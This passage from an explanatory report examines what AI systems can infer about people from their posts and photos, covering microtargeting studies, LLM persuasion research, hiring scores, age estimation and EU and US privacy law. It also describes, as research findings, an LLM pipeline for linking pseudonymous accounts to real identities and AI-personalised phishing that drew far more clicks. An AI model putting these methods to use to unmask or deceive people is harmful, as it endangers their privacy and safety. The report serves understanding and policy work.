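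Sweeney later estimated that these three details single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

Inferred traits are vaguer than a date of birth, but they narrow a search in the same way. If the traits are independent, the number of people who fit is roughly:

people left = population × share with trait 1 × share with trait 2 × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the night-shift worker lives in a town with 100,000 adults. Half are women, 13% are aged 27 to 34, 5% work nights and 2% commute by ferry. Multiplying these gives 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 6.5 people who match all four facts. None of the facts identifies anyone on its own, but a person could check six or seven profiles in an afternoon for one that mentions *Middlemarch*.

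Each added inference also makes an error more likely. If the four inferences are independent and each is 90% likely to be right, there is a 34% chance that at least one is wrong. In that case the search excludes the worker, and any name it produces belongs to someone else.

### Harm from right guesses and from wrong ones

A correct inference can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a sexual orientation to people the person wanted to keep it from. It can also help others take advantage of that person. For example, a casino could aim its advertisements at people whose personality makes them more prone to gambling problems.

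A wrong inference harms a person because others act on it as if it were true. A lender might charge them more or an employer might reject them, and they usually can't object because nobody tells them the profile exists.

More accurate models make fewer wrong inferences, but they also correctly reveal more people's private traits. A developer who promises to fix a profiling system by improving its accuracy is therefore addressing only the harm from wrong inferences.

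### Cambridge Analytica

Ordinary advertising profiles are fairly crude. Ullah, Boreli and Kanhere describe in *Privacy in targeted advertising* (2020) how Google sorts people by gender, age bracket, household income and interests, partly from the apps on their phones. In their tests, a phone's list of interests stopped changing after about 24 hours of activity, and the same apps always produced the same interests. Of the 1,200 apps they tried, 1,143 left the interests as "Unknown".

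Alexander Nix, chief executive of the British political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, promoted the company as able to sway voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. The firm worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

Much of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook at the time also allowed apps to collect data about their users' friends. The company obtained data on 87 million people, as Andrews (2018) reported for Stanford's business school. More than 99% of them had never taken the quiz, so this was a very clear breach of contextual integrity.

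In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the company had deceived even the people who did take it. They were told the app would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs.

*Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* retells former Cambridge Analytica employee Christopher Wylie's account of psychological profiles of 230 million Americans. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the company's files and reported to Parliament in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard. It found that the models had some success with people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and that some of the company's own staff doubted them.

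The regulator also found that the firm was not significantly involved in the Brexit referendum, although *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* links it to the Vote Leave campaign. A parliamentary committee still considered such targeting "more invasive than obviously false information" because it plays on people's fears and prejudices. None of these inquiries measured whether the advertisements had changed anyone's vote.

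### Do matching advertisements work?

Andrews put that question to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who said yes. Kosinski was referring to three experiments published a few months earlier in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The experiments used real Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people.

Facebook didn't let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a substitute. In the myPersonality data, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. The researchers used such Likes to show women advertisements for a beauty shop, with one version for extraverts and another for introverts. They also used Likes to advertise a crossword app, with one version for people high in openness and another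 for people low in openness. The table gives purchases from the shop and installations of the app per 100,000 people reached.

| Audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatching advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women (beauty shop) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women (beauty shop) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| People low in openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| People high in openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

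Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something from the beauty shop. But only 390 of the 3.1 million women bought anything, and matching added about one purchase for every 19,000 women and had no effect on clicks. Still, the matching advertisements earned about 410% of their cost in profit, compared with 219% and 300% for the mismatching ones. For the crossword app, matching clearly helped only with people low in openness.

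Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that the experiments weren't properly randomised. Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, and that difference might explain the sales. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to account for their results. The objection is still serious, because the researchers couldn't see how Facebook's software selected people.

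Comparing a tailored advertisement with a mismatched one also makes targeting look more effective, because a company without profiles would show everyone an ordinary advertisement. Only the third experiment compared tailored and ordinary advertisements, for a puzzle game with a mostly introverted audience. The usual text began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored one included "Phew! Hard day?" Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. Some of this gain may have come from the tailored text being better in general, although the researchers' additional analysis suggests that this wasn't the only reason.

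### When an LLM writes the message

Writing a separate advertisement for each personality used to take a copywriter's time. For their 2024 paper *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write such advertisements from prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, they tested 33 effects of matching a message to its reader. Thirty went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

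The most realistic experiment compared personalised advertisements with generic ones for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike shoes. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. There was no significant difference for the shoes. All these figures come from asking people how persuasive a message seemed or how much they would pay, and nobody bought anything. In the only experiment registered in advance, personalisation improved people's ratings of the messages but not the amounts they would pay or donate.

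The result was different for political messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 facts about a participant, such as age, gender, education and party, and had it write a message for that person on one of four issues. Other participants saw a message tailored to someone else's traits, or a generic message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions, compared with a control group.

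| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader instead of one made no clear difference. One possible reason is that the model wrote for a stereotype, such as the typical Democrat, and put off readers who didn't fit it. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against treating these results as proof that personalisation doesn't work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting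 it.

Personal facts might matter more in a conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's side were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 when it had these facts than with a human who didn't. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812) when they weren't equally persuasive.

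Without personal facts, GPT-4 wasn't clearly better than a human, and humans who had the facts did no better than humans who didn't. But the difference between GPT-4 with and without them only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04), so it could easily shrink in a larger study.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a smaller effect. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 LLMs about political issues. The researchers tried three ways of giving the models personal information, and together these added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion. No method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt, but it also produced more false statements. This suggests that inaccurate arguments are a bigger danger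 than personalized ones.

Later studies haven't settled whether tailored messages persuade people better than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages weren't clearly better than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals brought in more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people liked personality-based advertisements by an LLM about as much as those by human experts, choosing the LLM's 51.1% of the time. When both used general techniques such as appeals to authority, people chose the LLM's advertisements 59.1% of the time. These results show how well LLMs write compared with human experts, but they don't measure how much tailoring adds. In November 2026,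 *Sensed but Not Told* still described the evidence as divided.

These experiments mostly gave the model facts that people had reported about themselves. A company that had to infer the facts would often get them wrong, and wrong tailoring seems to be worse than none. In the donation studies, appeals that used false personal details consistently did worst. Wrongly tailored messages also did worse than generic ones in Hackenburg and Margetts, averaging 3.12 points against 6.20. At a correlation of 0.33, a program puts 39% of people on the wrong side of the median for a trait, so an advertiser who relies on its guesses could lose much of any benefit from tailoring.

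Personality-based advertising therefore looks like a modest commercial tool with little proven power over elections, but the people it does influence can't easily defend themselves. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people a pop-up warning when a political advertisement matched their personality, and the matching advertisements were still more persuasive than others.

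### Scoring job applicants

Humantic AI and Crystal sell personality scores to recruiters, and other companies score recorded video interviews.

Suppose a recruiter wants conscientious staff because they tend to do better work. Research on employees has found a correlation of about 0.2 between conscientiousness and job performance. If a program's scores correlate with conscientiousness at 0.33 and are related to performance only through conscientiousness, their correlation with performance is 0.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.07. By the arcsine formula from the previous section, the program would place 52% of applicants on the correct side of the median for performance, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

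Defenders of these products can fairly reply that human interviewers are poor judges too. But the software doesn't always treat everyone alike, which is an advantage they might claim for it. In the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal described earlier, the same person could get different scores from a CV and a LinkedIn profile. In 2021 reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a program that estimated the Big Five from interview videos. An actor's scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and adding a bookcase to the background changed them too.

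A human interviewer who favors applicants with bookcases behind them affects the applicants at one company, but if a hundred companies buy a program with the same bias, it may reject the same person at all of them.

Applicants rarely complain about such scores because they rarely find out about them. Kyle Behm, an American student, learned why the supermarket chain Kroger had turned him down only because a friend who worked there told him that his answers to a personality questionnaire had marked him as a poor candidate. Behm had received treatment for bipolar disorder, and some of the questions reminded him of a test he had taken in hospital. When a program scores people from their old posts instead of a questionnaire, they may not even know that they were tested.

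Most of the documented complaints concern interviews and formal tests. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the FTC about HireVue, which used software to analyse applicants' words and faces in recorded interviews. The group argued that applicants couldn't find out how the software had judged them. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces because they added little to what it could learn from speech.

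In Massachusetts, which bans lie detectors in hiring, job applicant Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a HireVue interview that included questions about integrity. Baker alleged that software had analysed applicants' expressions and scored them for traits such as conscientiousness. A judge let the case proceed in 2024, but it later settled, so no court decided whether the interview counted as a lie detector or whether its scores were accurate.

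The American Civil Liberties Union complained to the FTC in 2024 about Aon, a company that sells personality tests and AI-scored interviews to employers. The ACLU argued that some of the traits these tests measure are close to the signs of autism, depression and anxiety, so rejecting someone for a low score may amount to rejecting them for a disability. If so, a more accurate test would make the problem worse, because it would detect those signs more reliably.

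### Guessing who is under 18

Some online services now estimate people's age from their behaviour instead of simply accepting the date of birth they enter. YouTube started doing this in the United States in August 2025, using signals such as the videos people search for and watch and the age of their account. OpenAI introduced age estimation in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times when the user is usually active and changes in use over time.

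If ChatGPT's model predicts that someone is under 18, the service limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting. YouTube turns off personalised advertising for people it judges to be minors, so inferring their age protects them from some other uses of their data.

There is a good case for such checks. Children can easily lie about their date of birth, and a chatbot can do more harm to a lonely 14-year-old than a website that only displays text. OpenAI announced its plans a few weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Predicting age also lets most adults through without showing identification, whereas requiring it from everyone would mean collecting sensitive data from every adult.

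The cost falls on the adults whom the model gets wrong, and a cautious company will accept many such mistakes. Suppose the model gives someone a probability *p* of being a minor. The company should restrict the account if the expected harm of leaving a minor unprotected is greater than the expected harm of restricting an adult:

*p* × (harm of missing a minor) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of restricting an adult)

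If a company considers missing a minor nine times as bad as restricting an adult, it should restrict everyone whose estimated probability of being a minor is above 0.1. Nine out of ten people just above that threshold are adults. OpenAI takes a similarly cautious approach and defaults to the teenage version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident about a user's age. If a service has 500 million adult users and misjudges 2% of them as minors, ten million adults get the wrong version.

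OpenAI didn't publish an error rate when it introduced the system, so nobody outside the company could say who was most likely to be misclassified. A teacher who asks about homework every evening might look like a pupil, and so might a parent who shares an account with a child.

An adult misjudged as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that checks identities. They therefore have to hand over something more sensitive than the behaviour that led to the misjudgement. Age estimates from faces can also be wrong, and an error of a few years matters most to people who have just turned 18. Stored documents can also be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from one of its suppliers. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal against decisions about their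 age.

Still, adults whom the model mistakes for minors notice the error and can object, unlike most rejected job applicants. Minors mistaken for adults have no reason to report it, so the company may never learn of the errors the system is meant to prevent.

### Scammers, stalkers and anonymous accounts

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and a scammer can use personal facts to make them look genuine. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. The rate was 54% for emails written by an AI system that had first searched the web for each person's work and interests, the same as for emails written by human experts.

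Each group had only about 25 people, and the ordinary emails may have been worse in other ways. But the difference is far larger than any effect of personality in the advertising experiments. Knowing what project someone is working on is probably much more useful to a scammer than knowing how extraverted they are.

Stalkers also look for specific facts. In 2019 Japanese police arrested a man on suspicion of attacking a pop singer near her home. He reportedly told them that he had found her train station by enlarging the reflection in her eyes in a selfie and comparing it with Google Street View. He did this by hand, but VLMs and agents like the profile-builder that costs under $3 per person make this kind of search possible for people unwilling to do that much work.

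Some people post under a pseudonym to protect themselves. To test how well this works, Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an LLM agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%, and gave the wrong name for 25. It made no guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

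The researchers acknowledge that these people hadn't hidden their identities, so they had probably been less careful than someone with something to hide. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent suggested names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of those answers correct, although they couldn't be certain.

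Lermen and colleagues built a four-step system to compare thousands of accounts at once. First, an LLM extracts facts from each account's posts, such as the writer's job, interests and writing style. The system then turns these facts into embeddings and finds the most similar profiles in another collection. Next, a stronger LLM compares the best candidates and picks one. Finally, the system drops any match whose confidence is too low.

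When the researchers set the last step so strictly that 99% of the remaining matches were right, the system still linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older method that didn't use LLMs linked 0.1%. Without the third step, the system linked only 4.4%. On a harder task, linking the same person's comments in different Reddit forums about films, it found only 2.8% of the matches.

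In most of these tests, every account had a true match in the collection. In real life, the person may not be there, and then any name the system gives is wrong. This matters both to an employer who wants to know which employee wrote an anonymous complaint and to an investigator trying to trace a harasser. Even with the easy Hacker News profiles, one in ten of the agent's answers named the wrong person.

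### What people think when they see the inferences

In a May 2026 study, Monteiro and colleagues examined how people react when they see what an LLM can infer about them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a program that listed inferences about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant picked about six inferences to rate, and the program added about six more that it classified as especially sensitive.

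The participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort with the 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and one compared the list to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but had expected. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

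Participants were more often uncomfortable about being misjudged than about being accurately profiled. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of these. They considered far fewer to be wrong, but were uncomfortable with 22 of those. One inference presented a detail from a job advertisement that the participant had pasted into ChatGPT as a fact about the participant.

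They also cared a great deal about who would use an inference. The table shows their average comfort rating, out of 5, for each of three possible recipients.

| Inferences about | The AI platform, to improve its answers | Advertisers | Outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

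Contextual integrity predicts this pattern, since the inference stays the same across each row and only the recipient and purpose change. Participants felt they had made a deal with the platform but not with an advertiser. Even the nine people most concerned about privacy were fairly comfortable with the platform's own use (3.56).

The study probably makes people look more relaxed about these inferences than they are. All 18 participants already used ChatGPT regularly, and most used LLMs every day, so the study left out people who avoid chatbots because of privacy concerns. The inferences also stayed within the study unless a participant chose to share them, and nobody lost a job or received a strange email because of them.

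People seem more alarmed when a model works from their pictures. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what vision-language models can infer from photos and videos. One had posted a picture of a pigeon and was "dumbfounded" when a model named the street. Eight worried that someone could use such a model to identify them and publish their details. Several also feared wrong inferences.

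It is much less certain whether people then post less. Some of those 17 said they blurred parts of their videos or were more selective about what they shared, though many doubted this would stop an advanced model. But these are self-reports, and Monteiro and colleagues didn't follow their participants afterwards. They also cite earlier research in which seeing a privacy dashboard made people less concerned.

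The best-known evidence that surveillance changes online behaviour is Jonathon Penney's 2016 finding that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Because the study looked at government surveillance and reading, it doesn't show whether unease about personality scores changes what people post. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group what software can infer about them, leaving a similar group alone, and counting what both groups post over the following months. No such experiment appears to have been published.

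## What does the law say about inferred traits?

The company that profiles the night-shift worker ends up with a record the worker didn't supply, such as "27 to 34, female, high openness, low extraversion". The worker may be able to see the record, dispute it or stop the company from using it if the law treats it as the worker's personal data, but not if the law treats it as only the company's opinion. EU and California law both treat such guesses as personal data, though they attach different rights to them. US federal law has no general rule on them.

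### A guess as personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), interpreted the same definition in an older law in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script, but the examining institute refused, saying that a script isn't personal data. The CJEU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. By this reasoning, a label such as "low extraversion" is the worker's personal data even if it is wrong.

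The GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, interests, reliability or behaviour. These are only examples, so personality, age and gender can fall under the definition too.

A company can legally profile people in the EU if it has one of the grounds the GDPR lists, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. A post being public isn't one of these grounds. The company normally has to tell people that it holds data about them, including data it generated itself, and give them a copy if they ask. Anyone can stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing by objecting, without giving a reason. None of this applies to someone who profiles a neighbour purely out of private curiosity, because the GDPR excludes personal and household activities.

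The right to correct errors is harder to use on a guess. An age estimate of "27 to 34" is plainly wrong if the worker is 41. But "low extraversion" may have no agreed right answer, since two questionnaires can give different results. And "60% likely to be an introvert" can be a sound estimate even for an extravert. In Nowak's case, the CJEU noted that a candidate can't use this right to improve wrong answers after the exam, but can use it if someone mixed up the exam scripts. Humantic AI's confusion of a student with one of their references would be a similar error.

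### When a guess reveals something sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which a company may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* lists these as data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The special categories don't include age, gender or personality.

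Data that isn't sensitive in itself can reveal sensitive facts. In Lithuania, the heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the couple's sexual orientation from that name. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the CJEU held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data.

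The GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. The CJEU rejected this distinction because it would have weakened the protection. According to the court's summary, data that only indirectly reveal sensitive information get the same protection as data that state it.

Two later rulings extended this to wrong and uncertain inferences. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

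This reading closes a loophole, since a company could otherwise avoid the rules by guessing people's religion instead of asking. But it could also turn almost everything people write into sensitive data, because a good enough model can infer something on the list from almost any collection of posts. The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes such categories unworkable, and that laws should be based on how companies use data and what harm this does.

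Personality scores are a borderline case. An employer who uses high neuroticism scores to avoid hiring people with depression is arguably processing health data, even though a high score isn't a diagnosis. The CJEU hasn't decided such a case.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically refusing an online loan application is the standard example. According to guidelines by EU privacy regulators, choosing which advertisement to show someone usually has no such effect, but repeatedly showing ads for expensive loans to someone in financial trouble might.

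A company that only sells scores could argue that it doesn't make decisions about people. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the result to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete her data. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to say how much weight it gives each factor, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

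In case C-634/21, the CJEU (2023) ruled that SCHUFA's credit score is itself a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the customer couldn't get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

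The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

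The ruling clearly affects companies like Humantic AI and Crystal, which could otherwise say that their customers make the hiring decisions. If a recruiter almost always rejects people with low scores, the company that produced the scores may be making the decisions. If the recruiter treats the score as one of many considerations, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, but applicants can rarely tell how the recruiter used the score.

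### Explaining a score without giving away the model

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court documents, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found, through an automated assessment, that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which didn't fit with the refusal. It claimed that any further details were a trade secret.

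In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Even if its model is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it to contest the result.

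The court suggested telling the person how much the outcome would have changed if their data had been different. In the invented openness model from the first section, each exclamation mark lowered the score by 0.1, and the night-shift post scored 0.8 against a threshold of 0.5. A useful explanation would be "with three more exclamation marks, the model would not have rated you as open". This would show the worker how arbitrary the model is, which the formula alone might not.

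An LLM has no short list of weights to work from. A company can ask the model for its reasons, but these may not be the real ones, as Zhang and colleagues found when they hid the objects that a video model had cited. A safer method would be to change or remove a post, run the model again and report whether the answer changes.

The CJEU held that a company can't refuse to answer just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The company can still keep its model secret from the public, and a later section covers the technical reasons for doing so.

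### What the AI Act bans

The GDPR regulates data about people, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. The Act bans some systems and classes others as high-risk. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but they must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and let humans supervise the systems.

One ban covers biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their faces, voices or other physical or behavioural characteristics. It applies to systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that uses biometric data to sort users by assumed sexual orientation.

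Whether the ban applies depends largely on the type of input. Categorising people by their clothing or social media activity isn't biometric categorisation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban may therefore cover a program that infers sexual orientation from a profile picture, but it doesn't cover one that infers it from captions. The GDPR still restricts the program that uses captions, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

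Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* describes another ban, on inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to emotions inferred from biometric data, so it would cover software that judges from an applicant's face whether they are nervous, but not a program that finds anger in an email. Personality isn't an emotion, though software that rates someone's agreeableness from their smile comes close to what the ban covers.

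Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that draft guidelines explicitly exclude age and gender from both the bans and the high-risk rules for biometric categorisation, even if a company estimates them from faces or typing patterns for advertising or age checks. They are excluded because they aren't special categories under the GDPR. Personality isn't one either, so the same reasoning should apply to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was published in May, and the guidelines are not law.

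The AI Act also classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, including those for recruiting people and evaluating job applicants, whatever data they work from. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles people.

| What the system does | Status | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Infers race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
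| Infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Infers health from biometric data | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Estimates age or gender from a face | Not high-risk in itself, but users of the system must tell people about it | 2 August 2026 |
| Infers personality from a face | Probably the same as age and gender | 2 August 2026 |
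| Profiles job applicants from any data | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk rules for hiring and biometrics were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the first of them had only just appeared.

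### No general rule in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law and no federal law on biometric data, so people have no general federal right to see, correct or delete what a company has inferred about them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against Cambridge Analytica, but it usually has to show a broken promise or serious harm.

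Some narrower laws do apply to inferred traits. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that sell employers reports on people's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". An employer needs the applicant's written permission before getting such a report, and must show the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute errors. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters without following these rules. The act doesn't cover employers who make such profiles themselves.

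Discrimination laws also limit what employers may do with an inference. An employer who estimates that an applicant is 52 and rejects them because of that age breaks the federal law against age discrimination, but making the estimate isn't illegal in itself.

### California counts inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile of someone's traits, such as their characteristics, "psychological trends", attitudes, intelligence or abilities. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above about $27 million and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of data. Since 2023 it has fully covered job applicants, whom most other state privacy laws leave out.

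The act excludes much publicly available information. But in a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that a company must disclose inferences it draws from public records, even if it doesn't have to disclose the records themselves. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, but if it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it has to justify this. The opinion isn't binding on courts, and its examples were official records rather than public posts such as tweets.

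Californians can also ask a company to correct inaccurate information. The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information the company collected *from* the person. The night-shift worker could have the company delete a form they filled in, but perhaps not the extraversion score. They also can't use this act to sue over a hidden profile, because it allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches and otherwise leaves enforcement to the state.

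California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending or healthcare. Companies must tell people before using it, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and usually let people opt out. They don't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer, or if they use a hiring tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

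A company can avoid California's rules on automated decisions by involving a human, but the human must know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more specific than the GDPR's, which asks whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. But California has no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling, which can make the seller of a score responsible for the decision.

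### Face scans in Illinois

Illinois has the strictest American law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company needs a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their "face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

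The act excludes photographs and demographic data, so it covers neither the photo VirtualIdentity starts with nor the label it produces, such as "female". Between those steps, VirtualIdentity records the positions of facial landmarks, which may well be a scan of face geometry. Several federal judges have accepted that such a scan can come from a photo.

It is harder to say whether the act covers scans that nobody uses for identification. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the act doesn't cover numbers that can't identify anyone. Facebook had computed such numbers from the faces of people without accounts while looking for matches with its users. Under this ruling, a shop camera that estimates customers' ages and immediately discards the measurements might fall outside the act. A company that stores a scan next to an applicant's name has a weaker defence. In 2024,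 a judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a case over HireVue's face analysis.

It's also unclear whether a VLM performs a "scan of face geometry", since it may guess an age without measuring distances between points on the face. The Illinois legislature wrote the definition when face software mostly used such measurements.

### A recruiter with a chatbot

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applicants for a warehouse job, including the night-shift worker. She pastes each applicant's public posts into an LLM, asks it to score their conscientiousness and extraversion, and invites the top 20 to an interview without ever looking at the other 180 applications.

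If the warehouse is in France, the posts and the scores are personal data. The recruiter needs a legal ground for using them and must tell the applicants what she is doing. EU regulators warned in 2017 that employers shouldn't assume they may use someone's profile just because it is public. Some posts will also reveal special categories of sensitive data, for example when an applicant mentions a union meeting or a husband. The law makes an exception for sensitive facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but this is unlikely to cover facts the LLM inferred.

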